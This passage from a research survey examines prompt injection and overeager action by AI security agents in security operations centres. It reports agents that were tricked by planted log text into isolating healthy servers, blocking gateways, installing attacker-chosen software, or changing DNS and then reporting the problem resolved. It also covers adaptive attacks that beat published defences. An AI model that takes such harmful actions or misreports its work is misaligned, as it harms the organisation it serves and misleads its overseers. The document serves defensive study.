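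One of Barnes's measures helps separate the two causes. It counts episodes in which a model used a detail from the planted text in an action, such as a domain name that appeared nowhere else. GPT-5.2 did this in no episodes with crude commands, in 25% with text that resembled ordinary security material, and in about 7% with more complex text, such as instructions in several languages. These percentages appear to be shares of all 40 episodes, so they cover at most 13. GPT-5.2 took a wrong action in 33 episodes, and in at least 20 of those its actions showed no sign of the planted text by this measure. For Sonnet 4.5, the figure is at least 10 of 18.

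Those numbers suggest that overeagerness caused many, perhaps most, of the mistakes. But an attacker who wanted to shut down a healthy server would plant text that names it, and the measure could miss that text because the agent would also have seen the name in genuine logs.

The pattern of GPT-5.2's mistakes also points to overeagerness. According to *frontier security agents lack restraint*, the model repeatedly isolated the computer an attacker would be expected to move to next, and blocked harmless billing and human-resources domains. Barnes thinks the model had learned to treat such systems as likely targets and acted on that expectation before checking. This is plausible, though it's unclear from the post whether the planted texts named the same systems.

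Barnes's explanation for Sonnet 4.5's caution is less convincing. He suggests it may reflect the priority Anthropic's published guidance gives to safety, but the two newer Claude models had the highest rates of wrong action in the table. The test conditions may explain some of the differences. The prompt listed every containment tool and gave examples of its use, which may have encouraged models to use them. *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026) notes that the models ran with their default settings, so Kimi K2.5 reasoned before answering but Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 did not.

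In *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, Addington tested an agent running GPT-4 on 50 artificial incidents, five times each. Fifteen were unusual but harmless events with nothing planted in them, and the agent took a wrong action in 14% of those runs. Another 15 contained either planted commands or forged logs that blamed the company's own systems, and the agent took a wrong action in 22% of those runs.

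So an agent can overreact without an attacker. Addington's results don't show how much planted text increases overreaction, because the two groups contained different incidents and the gap is about six runs out of 75. A separate program that checked each action against the company's records reduced both figures to zero, but it also blocked 6% of the agent's correct responses to real threats.

A security team needs to know which cause it faces, because filtering out planted text won't restrain an agent that acts on every alert, and a more cautious agent may still believe well-made false evidence. Shah makes a similar distinction in *LogJack*, warning that an agent that runs every command it finds in a log is dangerous even without an attacker.

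### Actuator hijacking

Nguyen uses the term "actuator hijacking" for attacks in which text in a log makes an automated security operations center (SOC) carry out a harmful privileged action. The actuator is whatever carries out the decision, such as a firewall. In this threat model, the attacker has no access to the SOC and can only cause logged activity on a monitored computer.

Nguyen tested the idea on a working detection and response system in which a model read the logs and sent its decisions straight to the firewall. Without extra defences, planted text caused a harmful action in three of eight scenarios. In one of them, the system blocked its own network gateway, the device that connects a network's computers to other networks. Blocking a gateway can disconnect all of those computers at once, which can do far more damage than isolating one server.

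The proposed defence limits where the details of an action can come from. For instance, before the firewall blocks an address, the system must trace that address to a trusted field with a record of where its data came from. An address that appears only in the model's reasoning doesn't qualify, because the model may have copied it from planted text.

With the full defence, none of the eight attack scenarios succeeded. With only eight scenarios, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about one in three. Nguyen also tested only one model in one installation. The argument for the defence rests more on its design, which puts the rule outside the model, like Santos-Grueiro's check on permitted actions.

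Even so, the rule checks only where an address came from, not whether it should be blocked. An attacker who controls one computer could use it to send suspicious traffic to or through a healthy server, whose address would then appear in a genuine, correctly recorded field. The rule would also do little about an agent that acts too readily, like GPT-5.2 in OpenSec, whose wrong targets may well have come from genuine logs.

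An attacker may even be able to choose when an agent starts work. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked agents that find and fix faults in computer systems, again without inside access. They sent malformed requests to a test application, which recorded parts of them in its error messages. In one run, 120 requests produced 29 log entries containing the planted text. The large number of errors also set off an alert, which activated the agent.

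The planted text gave a false but plausible cause for the errors, along with a harmful fix. An agent running GPT-4o accepted both and proposed installing software from a source the attacker had chosen. The agent also added the server's real version number, which was not in the planted text and made the false diagnosis more believable. Ordinary prompt injection was much less effective, because the agent usually flagged it as suspicious.

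Pasquini and colleagues wanted the agent to weaken the system rather than shut it down. An attacker who wanted an outage could presumably describe a fault that only a shutdown would fix, but the researchers do not report testing this.

Tenet's test of Claude Code, mentioned earlier for its 90% success rate, shows how such an action could go unnoticed. SecurityWeek reports that an analyst only had to ask the agent to review a blocked request. The agent changed DNS settings so that the company's domain pointed to the attacker, then reported the issue as resolved.

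All of these results come from researchers. OODA Loop's *Adversaries hijacked AI security tools at 90+ organizations* reported in April 2026 that attackers had used planted prompts to steal passwords and cryptocurrency through AI tools in 2025. None of those tools could change a firewall. Attackers had not yet exploited agents with that power on a large scale.

### One missed intrusion against many false alarms

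Whether an agent should act on its own depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. For example, a company might have one busy order server and many laptops. The figures in this example are invented.

| Invented figure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Loss from a missed intrusion | $500,000 |
| Wrongly isolating the order server for two hours | $20,000 |
| Wrongly isolating a laptop | $200 |
| Chance that a real attacker finishes during the 30 minutes an analyst needs to check | 10% |
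| Expected loss from waiting when the attack is real (10% of $500,000) | $50,000 |

One missed intrusion costs as much as 25 wrongful isolations of the order server. If the only choice were between isolating the server and ignoring the alert, the agent should isolate it whenever the chance of a real attack was above about 4%. In OpenSec, Sonnet 4.5 took no containment action in 15 of its 40 episodes, and the attacker reached the stage of sending data out in all 15. At these prices, that would cost $7.5 million. GPT-5.2 took wrong actions in 33 episodes, which would cost $660,000 at one isolation each. This comparison assumes that GPT-5.2's correct actions stopped every attack, which Barnes doesn't report.

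OpenSec favours quick action in this comparison because every episode contains a real attack. In a SOC, many alerts are harmless, and an agent that doesn't isolate a server would usually ask an analyst rather than ignore the alert.

Let *p* be the chance that the alert is real, *D* the expected loss from waiting when it is, and *W* the cost of a wrongful isolation. Acting immediately costs less on average when

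*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently *p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

For the order server, this gives 20,000 / 70,000, or about 29%. For a laptop, it gives 200 / 50,200, or about 0.4%. The formula assumes that isolation stops the attack, that the analyst always decides correctly after half an hour, and that an intrusion through a laptop would cost as much as one through the server.

Now suppose the order server produces 20 serious alerts in a year, of which eight are real attacks. An alert then has a 40% chance of being real, so automatic isolation is worthwhile. An attacker can lower that chance until isolation is no longer worthwhile by planting evidence that sets off more false alerts.

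| Invented year | Real attacks | False alerts | Cost of isolating automatically | Cost of waiting for an analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted evidence | 8 | 12 | $240,000 | $400,000 |
| 8 planted alerts | 8 | 20 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| 30 planted alerts | 8 | 42 | $840,000 | $400,000 |

With eight planted alerts, automatic isolation is no better than waiting, and with 30 it costs more than twice as much. Real attacks are still just as dangerous, but an alert is much weaker evidence of one. The agent may stay as confident as before, because the attacker writes the false evidence to be convincing.

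An attacker can also wait for the busiest shopping day, when a two-hour outage might cost $100,000. On that day, the agent should be at least 67% sure before it isolates the server. If it still uses the ordinary threshold of 29%, it will act too readily.

Automatic isolation of laptops is much harder to undermine. The attacker would need to cause more than 250 false alerts for every real attack before isolating laptops automatically did more harm than waiting. Acting automatically is easiest to justify when a wrong action does little harm, a real attack moves quickly and the evidence is hard to fake. A security software record of a laptop encrypting thousands of its own files is much better evidence than a line in another machine's log implicating the laptop.

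The attacker can also gain from how the company reacts. After several wrongful isolations of the order server, the team may reasonably decide that an analyst must approve the next one. The planted alerts then stop causing outages, but a real attack on the server can run for the 30 minutes that automatic isolation was meant to prevent. If the planted alerts continue, the analyst has to review them alongside the real one, which may lengthen the wait.

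## Whether analysts notice that the advice is wrong

An attack on an AI assistant works only if the analyst believes the wrong advice, so the danger depends on how often analysts catch the error.

Automation bias leads to what researchers often call over-reliance, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines as relying on AI without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. The opposite error, under-reliance, is rejecting correct advice. The same group of people can make both errors. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which used a task unrelated to security, over-reliance was 35% to 37% and under-reliance was 41% to 42%. Telling analysts to trust the assistant less is therefore a poor remedy by itself, because they may also start to ignore its correct warnings.

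### What analysts ask for

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), the study of SOC queries mentioned at the start, provides the best field evidence. It covers 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems, sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. Only about 4% of the queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Among the 950 queries about commands, 3% asked for one, all from just seven analysts. Most analysts wanted an explanation of a command or code, or help with their writing.

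Singh and colleagues conclude that the analysts kept the decisions for themselves. The analysts' questions fit that conclusion, but an explanation can settle a decision as effectively as a verdict. When GPT-4 explained commands, its answers often included an inferred purpose and pointed out suspicious behaviour. If a cover story makes the model describe data theft as a routine backup, an analyst who asked only what the command does still receives the false explanation the attacker intended.

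The study did not measure whether GPT-4's answers or the analysts' decisions were correct. One analyst stopped using the model after two wrong answers in a row, so people do notice some errors. GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems, so analysts had to paste in whatever they wanted explained. This helped them because they had the original in front of them, which is not guaranteed with an assistant that fetches its own evidence. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* describes a planned follow-up with two years of data and analysts' own accounts.

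In interviews with Thurner and colleagues, a few practitioners admitted that they do not always check a model's output, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. One SOC manager said that when a model works well, someone skips a review because it's easier, then skips another, until the model is making decisions that nobody agreed to let it make. Practitioners also blamed time pressure, exhaustion and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when they share a decision with a machine.

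### False verdicts on phishing emails

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured what happens when the advice is wrong. Bono, who works for Microsoft, tested the company's phishing agent on 167 professional analysts from outside the company. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported, and could open a folder containing screenshots, the email's code and other evidence. Fifty-two analysts worked without the agent. Another 56 saw its verdict on the main screen and could read a short justification in the folder. The remaining 59 received the emails in the order the agent had set, but did not know that the agent existed.

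Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and catching a malicious email earned four times as many points as clearing a harmless one.

The agent had judged all the emails correctly, so Bono had to add mistakes. In each analyst's queue, Bono labeled one malicious email "not malicious" and gave it the justification from a similar harmless email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message received the justification for a genuine one. Bono also labeled one harmless email "malicious". The table shows how often analysts got each kind of email wrong.

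| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts wrong without the agent | Analysts wrong with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Correct | 18% | 12% |
| Malicious | Wrong | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless | Correct | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless | Wrong | 48% | 54% |

The agent's false claim that a malicious email was safe raised the share of analysts who missed it from 17% (about nine of 52) to 46% (about 26 of 56). Each analyst saw only one such email, so the true rate for the aided group could plausibly be anywhere from a third to 60%. The false claim that a legitimate email was malicious had no clear effect, although analysts working alone already called nearly half of those emails malicious, which left less room for the agent to mislead them. Reassurance also did more damage than warnings when language models reviewed code.

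Bono had told the aided group that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, and in the experiment 19 out of 20 were, so an analyst in a hurry had good reason to accept them. But the 95% figure covers only accidental errors. An attacker who can corrupt the verdict makes the agent wrong about the one email the attacker cares about, and the agent's accuracy on other emails does not protect the analyst.

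Part of the increase may have come from the order of the emails. The aided group first saw all the emails the agent had flagged, so the wrongly cleared email always came later, among 19 harmless ones. The unaided group saw the emails in random order. Another group of analysts received the emails in the agent's order but without its verdicts. They would be the right comparison group, but Bono does not report their miss rate for wrongly cleared emails.

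It is also unclear whether planted text would have produced more or fewer mistakes, because Bono chose the false justifications himself. A cover story written for the particular email might have convinced more analysts, but a clumsy injection might have produced an odd answer that revealed the attack.

### Beginners and programmers

The participants in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) were not professional analysts. Thirty-four judged emails and 24 judged records of network traffic, working alone in one round and with a language model they could question in the other. Participants missed 41% of intrusions alone and 25% with help from GPT-4, which missed half on its own. However, everyone in the intrusion test worked alone first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In the email test, where the order varied, participants missed 9% of phishing emails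 alone and 6% with help from Llama 2, a weaker model.

Tariq and colleagues also found that, across both tasks, participants replaced a wrong answer with the model's correct one 28 times, gave up a correct answer for a wrong one eight times, and ignored correct advice in another 14 cases. The advice did more good than harm largely because it was rarely wrong. In the email test 9% of the model's answers were incorrect, and in the intrusion test 13% were, while others were inconclusive. An attacker tries to raise the share of wrong answers in the cases that matter.

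The closest experiment to a deliberate attack tested programmers. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) gave some developers a coding assistant that had been poisoned to suggest insecure code, such as a fixed encryption key or a database query open to attack. These developers wrote more vulnerable code than a comparison group with no assistant, and security expertise did not prevent this. They thought the study was about something else, so a SOC analyst looking for an attack might be more suspicious.

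None of these experiments tested security analysts with advice that planted text had corrupted. The 46% from Bono's experiment is the closest available figure.

### Reasons and confidence scores

An assistant could explain its verdicts so that analysts know when to doubt them. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four kinds of explanation in a simulated alert queue. Twelve analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 alerts, four with each kind of explanation.

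| Explanation shown with the AI's recommendation | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| "What if" panel showing which facts would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence display with optional written reasons | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Participants decided fastest when given written reasons, but novices sometimes accepted those reasons uncritically. When shown only the confidence display, 42% of participants said they glanced at it and rarely inspected the details.

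The experiment had no unaided condition, and Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, does not report results separately for correct and wrong recommendations. The best display may therefore have helped people accept good advice without helping them reject bad advice. There is little other evidence from SOCs to settle this. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have tested how trust signals change analysts' decisions.

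Research outside security gives reason to doubt that analysts will notice wrong advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made teaching decisions with AI suggestions. When the AI gave only a wrong label, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 76%. When it gave written reasoning for a wrong answer, the two groups no longer differed significantly, so the tutors' advantage may have disappeared. One engineer made a similar point to Thurner and colleagues, that language models can reason soundly and still be wrong.

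Analysts may be more likely to notice wrong advice if the assistant links to its sources than if it explains its answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect answers, while clickable sources helped people accept correct answers and reject incorrect ones. Sources would not help if the attacker wrote them, as in the retailer example.

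Another option is for the assistant to offer alternative answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested "Top-2 assistance", which presumably showed people the model's two likeliest answers. It raised accuracy from 44% to 61% on questions the AI had answered correctly, and did not significantly change accuracy on questions the AI had got wrong. So wrong advice doesn't have to make people less accurate, although these were not security questions and nobody had tampered with the answers.

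Participants in the email test were also significantly more likely to follow Llama 2's advice when it sounded certain. An attacker can plant text that instructs the model to sound certain or gives it a confident sentence to repeat.

### When the assistant does net harm

Suppose that analysts miss 15% of attacks when they work alone, 5% with correct advice and 60% with corrupted advice. These figures are invented. Let *s* be the share of attacks that carry working manipulation. The miss rate with the assistant is then

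5% × (1 − *s*) + 60% × *s* = 5% + 55% × *s*.

This reaches 15% when *s* is 10/55, or about 18%. Beyond that point, the team would miss fewer attacks without the assistant.

The break-even share is the gain from correct advice (here 10 percentage points) divided by the gap between the miss rates with corrupted and correct advice (here 55 points). It is sensitive to the assumptions.

| Invented assumption | Break-even share |
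|---|---|
| Original example | 18% |
| Corrupted advice makes analysts miss 90% | 12% |
| Tired analysts miss 30% alone and 90% with corrupted advice | 29% |
| Original miss rates, but each manipulated attack does five times the damage of an ordinary one | 4% |

The change in the last row may be the most realistic, since an attacker who prepares text for a particular company's assistant has probably chosen a valuable target.

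Only manipulation that works counts towards *s*. Forged approvals changed 68% of the verdicts in Pandey and Bhujang's undefended classification test. At that rate, about 27% of attacks would have to carry forged approvals for 18% to carry manipulation that works. No published case shows planted text misleading a security team in a real attack, so the present share is probably far lower.

The agent's accidental errors also reduce its benefit, because a false verdict misleads the analyst whether or not an attacker caused it. Bono's results suggest that the agent stops helping once it wrongly clears roughly 15% to 18% of malicious emails. He designed the queues so that it wrongly cleared 20%, which he says is close to Microsoft's own measurements on large samples. If analysts reviewed every email at that error rate, they would miss about 19% of the malicious ones with the agent and 18% without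 it, so accidental errors alone would cancel the agent's benefit.

The true break-even could be much lower or higher than this estimate, because the drop in missed emails from 18% to 12% with correct advice was not statistically significant. The estimate also leaves out false alarms. Correct advice cut false alarms on harmless emails from 35% to 14%, which saves a SOC a good deal of work even if the SOC catches no more attacks.

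### What a person in the loop can catch

Analysts can correct a model's mistake only if they see the alert or email involved. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a triage system whose prompt states that a "false positive" verdict closes the alert, which may get no further human review. Microsoft's phishing agent also resolves the emails it classifies as harmless, and analysts see only the rest.

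Bono recommends automatically closing the cases the agent clears. He argues that analysts usually agree when the agent says an email is safe, so reviewing those verdicts takes time and adds little protection. Automatic closure does save time. On the original emails, where the agent made no mistakes, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. But in his own results, analysts caught 54% of the emails the agent had wrongly cleared. With automatic closure, they would have caught none unless someone later audited the closed cases.

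An AI model can remove many real attacks from analysts' view even when no one is trying to mislead it. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a test in which a model reviewed every alert. It cut false alarms by about 90%, from 32.7 a day to about three. But it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which the evidence it received included part of an attack. Of 39 attacks that the detection system had found, 12 to 17 disappeared completely from the analysts' queue, so even an analyst who checked every remaining alert carefully could not have caught them.

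When an item reaches a person, what they are likely to read depends on the interface. A corrupted summary may leave out the attack, and someone who reads only the summary will see nothing that contradicts it. Showing the original evidence is a clear improvement, but nearly half of Bono's analysts accepted the false reassurance even though the evidence was one link away. The evidence may also contain the cover story that misled the model. An analyst who opens the script and finds comments about a planned migration needs to check them against a record the attacker could not write to, such as the company's list of approved changes.

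The usual reply is that unaided analysts are a poor standard of comparison, because they miss attacks too when they are tired, and an assistant can catch some of those attacks. GPT-4, for example, helped the beginners find intrusions they would probably have missed. *Malware analysis assisted by AI with R2AI* (2025) describes one comparison in which an AI-assisted analysis found two functions that the human analysis had not listed, but missed an encrypted value that the person had found. In the invented example, tiredness raised the break-even point from 18% to 29%, even though corrupted advice also did more damage.

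There is good reason to use an assistant, particularly where the alternative is an exhausted analyst or no review at all. There is less reason to rely on the analyst to catch its mistakes, because the workload that makes help valuable also leaves less time to check it. Practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that models help junior staff most, but some thought only experts could reliably spot a model's errors. Experience may matter less for routine work. In Bono's experiment, analysts with under a year in the job found eight to nine percentage points more of the malicious emails than more experienced analysts did, probably because they handle reported phishing more often.

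Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment in which senior and junior analysts judge alerts under time pressure, with and without a model's advice. The researchers would vary the reasons, sources and confidence scores. If some of the advice came from a model whose input contained planted text, the experiment could replace the invented 60% with a measured rate.

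## Checks that limit the damage

Nearly half of the analysts in Bono's experiment accepted a false reassurance, so a SOC needs checks that work even when nobody is suspicious. Most are ordinary rules about what counts as evidence, who may close an alert and who approves an action. They limit the harm when a model fails to recognise planted text.

### One alert, step by step

Suppose an attacker's script on a company's file server copies 40,000 files to an outside address at two in the morning. The attacker has written comments in the script about a planned migration to a new storage provider, including a ticket number. The firewall records the transfer, and the size of the transfer triggers a high-severity SIEM alert. The assistant reads the alert and the script, then reports that the transfer is part of a routine migration and suggests closing the alert.

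The SOC should start with a **detection signal that does not pass through the model**. The SIEM rule triggers on the amount of data leaving the server, which a comment in a script can't change. The alert stays in the queue at its original severity, next to the assistant's summary, so analysts can still see it if the summary leaves out the transfer. The team therefore has to keep maintaining its detection rules, including noisy ones whose alerts the assistant usually handles.

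The assistant **may raise an alert's severity, but it may not lower it or close the alert** without evidence that a program can check. Here, the program searches the company's change register for an approved migration that names this server, destination and night. A real ticket number isn't enough, because an attacker could copy one from old emails. The program finds that the ticket is for replacing a printer, so the alert stays open.

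David C, in his article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), passes on a principle that supports this rule: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who sends a request to a web server has no right to close alerts, so a model reading that request shouldn't be allowed to close them either.

This check probably takes the most analyst time, because it gives up much of the work that automation saves. In the test described earlier, having a model review every alert removed nearly 30 false alarms a day. Under this rule, those alerts would return to the analysts unless a program could clear them. If each took ten minutes (an invented figure), that would add about five hours of work a day. Planted text can also still raise the severity of a decoy. The team can limit this by putting alerts whose severity the model raised in a separate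 queue, so they don't delay the others.

The analyst then needs to see **where each cited fact came from**.

| What the assistant cited | Origin | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 files went to an outside address | Firewall record | The company's firewall |
| The transfer is a planned migration | Comment in the script | Whoever wrote the script |
| The ticket number | Comment in the script | Whoever wrote the script |
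| The address belongs to a storage provider | Web page the assistant fetched | Whoever runs the website |

Ordinary software has to attach these labels while it collects the data, just as it has to group evidence by origin. The labels help an analyst judge what the assistant cited, but they don't help the analyst notice what it left out. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe the same limit in a tool that recommends products from customer reviews. Citations let a shopper check the praise for a recommended product, but they don't explain why the tool rejected the others. The researchers also warn that people ignore such information when reviewing it becomes tedious. Labels therefore require analysts' attention as well as engineering time.

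Next, the analyst **confirms the remaining claim in an original record**. The company's contracts would show whether it uses this storage provider. A link in the script or the assistant's summary would be unreliable, because the attacker may have supplied it. For advice about a vulnerability, the original record is usually the software maker's advisory. This check may take several minutes, or until morning if only one person can find the contract. Some claims have no trustworthy original record, as with the blog post about the payment server.

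The provider isn't named in the contracts, so the assistant recommends isolating the file server. Half the company uses that server, so the action needs **approval and a way to undo it**. The approver should know which work will stop, and the request should include instructions for reconnecting the server. Some actions can't be undone unless the team prepares first, for example by copying a suspicious file before deleting it.

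Asking for approval every time would teach people to click without reading. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) propose three levels of checks. These are based partly on the "zero trust" guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which the paper describes as adjusting controls to the sensitivity of an action and its circumstances. Read-only actions on public or internally open data need a basic check of where the data came from. Changes within the user's own environment need a quick confirmation if they involve untrusted data. Irreversible or externally visible actions need stronger approval, with more than one proof of identity. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, do not report testing these levels.

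An attacker might also forge the approval request. Beurer-Kellner et al. point out that someone who takes over an email assistant could use it to ask a colleague to approve a sensitive action or ignore an alert. The response system should therefore send the request, and ordinary software should fill in the details. Even a genuine request takes time, as in the order server example.

While investigating, the team finds that the same script ran on two other servers last month, before these rules existed, and that analysts closed both alerts because of the assistant's explanation. The team should **re-examine every conclusion the assistant drew from the same source**, including other alerts involving the script, the account that ran it, the outside address or the web page. It should also correct the old closing notes, in case the assistant uses them as precedents.

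The team can re-examine past verdicts only if it kept the assistant's inputs. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes and every tool it uses. He adds that attackers will probably need several attempts to refine their text, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. Complete logs take up storage and put sensitive data in one more place. Re-examining verdicts can also take a lot of work, since a popular threat feed may have influenced thousands of them.

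Some of these checks have experimental support, and others rest on judgement.

| Check | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Detection signal outside the model | Indirect: when a model filtered one system's alerts, some detected attacks disappeared from the queue |
| No closing without checkable evidence | Judgement; the nearest test is Addington's check of an agent's actions against company records |
| Origin of each fact | Measured for software, in Santos-Grueiro's tests of grouping. Judgement for labels that people read |
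| Confirmation in the original record | Judgement |
| Approval and a way back | Small tests support fixed limits on an agent's actions. Judgement for human approval |
| Re-examination after a failure | Judgement |

Researchers have measured better prompts more thoroughly than most of these checks, but a lot of error remained in the log and malware experiments.

### What random audits can find

Some wrong closures will get past all of these checks. A team can look for them by rechecking a random sample of closed alerts.

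Suppose the team has wrongly closed 20 attacks and rechecks 5% of its closures. Each attack has a 95% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that all 20 escape is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Random audits have only a 5% chance of catching a single wrong closure, so they are much better at revealing a campaign than a single intrusion. Even in a campaign of 20 attacks, the team would find only one on average. It would have to re-examine other verdicts from the same source to find the rest.

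This calculation assumes that the person rechecking an alert always recognises an attack. In Bono's experiment, analysts recognised 83% of the malicious emails in question without the agent, but only 54% when they saw its false verdict. The table applies those rates to a 5% audit.

| Attacks wrongly closed | Checker is always right | Checker does not see the verdict (83%) | Checker sees the verdict (54%) |
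|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| 5 | 23% | 19% | 13% |
| 20 | 64% | 57% | 42% |
| 60 | 95% | 92% | 81% |

Hiding the assistant's verdict from the checker should therefore make an audit more effective with almost no extra work. The figures in the last two columns are probably too high for a real campaign, because they assume that mistakes are independent. If all 20 attacks use the same cover story, a checker who believes it once may believe it every time.

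A SOC that closes 1,000 alerts a week and rechecks 5% of them would spend a little over eight hours on the 50 rechecks, at ten minutes each. If 20 of the closed alerts were real attacks, it would need to recheck about 14% of closures to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, even if the checkers never made a mistake. If only one were a real attack, it would need to recheck 95% for the same chance, so sampling would save little work.

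The team could use the same 50 rechecks more effectively if it labels evidence by source. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 closures depended on text an outsider could have written. If the team takes all 50 rechecks from that group, a single manipulated closure in it has a 50% chance of being rechecked instead of 5%. But the team would learn nothing about the other 900 closures, so it should choose some rechecks at random from all 1,000 to catch ordinary errors and missing labels. The advantage is also smaller in a SOC that handles mostly phishing emails, because outsiders wrote nearly all of that evidence.

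### Separating reading from deciding

Engineers can also design an agent so that planted text has less influence on its actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees against prompt injection. They recommend restricting an agent so that, once it has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful consequences. Their paper describes six ways to do this. The SOC examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the paper.

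| Design | Example in a SOC | What planted text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| **Action selector:** the model chooses from prepared actions and never sees the results | It turns "show me failed logins" into a prepared search | Nothing, if it is only in the results |
| **Plan then execute:** the model fixes the steps before reading any data | It plans to fetch a script, summarise it and send the summary to the server's owner | The contents of the summary |
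| **Map-reduce:** a separate model reads each item and returns a short, fixed answer | It gives a yes or no for each suspicious file | The answer for its own file |
| **Dual LLM:** one model has tools but never reads untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | One model requests a summary of the script, and the other writes it | Whatever the reading model returns |
| **Code then execute:** the model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | The program summarises several scripts and files the results | The contents that the program handles |
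| **Context minimisation:** the system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | It discards text that an analyst pasted in, once the search has run | The search itself |

In the map-reduce design, a model reads each file separately, so one malicious file can't change the verdict on another. This would prevent some of the failures that occur when a model reads many items together. But a malicious file can still affect its own verdict, which is enough for an attacker who wants that file to pass as harmless.

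CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is a detailed version of the code-then-execute design. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. Suppose an analyst asks a CaMeL agent to summarise the suspicious script and send the summary to the file server's owner:

1. A planning model sees only the analyst's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that will fetch the script, have it summarised, look up the owner and send the message.
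2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the script and writes the summary.
3. The program stores the summary and passes it on, but the planning model never reads it.
4. Before each use of a tool, ordinary software checks where the information came from and whether the company's policy allows this use.

If the attacker has planted a command to disable a user's account, the command fails because the program has no step that disables accounts. But the second model may still accept the cover story in the comments and describe a planned migration, and the program will then deliver that false summary to the right person.

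CaMeL controls which actions the agent takes and where information can go, but it can't check whether a statement in the data is true. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their designs. In one example, planted text in a calendar can't change who receives the day's schedule but can rewrite the schedule. In another, a CV can cause the model that reads it to overstate the candidate's experience.

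To verify the migration, the system has to compare the claim with a record the attacker couldn't write. The planning model could include that comparison in its program. The reading model would extract the ticket number, and ordinary code would look up the ticket and compare the server, destination and date. Planted text could supply a false ticket number but couldn't remove the comparison. This combination seems promising, though neither paper tests it in a SOC.

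CaMeL therefore protects a response agent more than an assistant, which has no powerful tools to misuse. Tallam and Miller make the related criticism that CaMeL checks the information that goes into tools but not the final text a person reads, so a summary could pass an attacker's instruction on to an employee. They suggest scanning the output for commands, suspicious links and contradictions with the task. This might catch a repeated instruction, but not a good cover story, which contains none of these.

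These designs also make agents slower and less flexible. Tallam and Miller estimate that CaMeL roughly doubles the number of requests to language models, and that reading ten emails could take more than ten seconds. A company with hundreds of tools would need to maintain a policy for each one. Investigations are also difficult to plan before reading any data, because the next step often depends on what was in the last log entry. If an unfamiliar server appears in the script, the analyst may have to make a new request to investigate it.

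The protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. All three used CaMeL. The coordinator put a summary of the database into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions. As a result, a command planted in the database made the messaging agent email the applicants' details to an outsider. A SOC could create the same weakness by letting a triage agent write instructions for a response agent.

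The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In their wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it individually, and 0% with the separate channels. The separate channels made agents less successful at their ordinary tasks, though only modestly for the strongest models. The weakness was rare in these tests, but an attacker who knew how a company's agents communicated could target it.

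### Why low scores on fixed tests can mislead

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which were revised to beat each one. Some of the defences were against prompt injection and others against "jailbreaks", in which users try to get forbidden content from a model. In their original evaluations, most had attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

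The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mostly used automated attacks. Their software proposed a text, scored the result, kept the most promising versions and revised them. They also held an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to defeat defences by hand. On a selected group of tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the contestants together succeeded in all of them.

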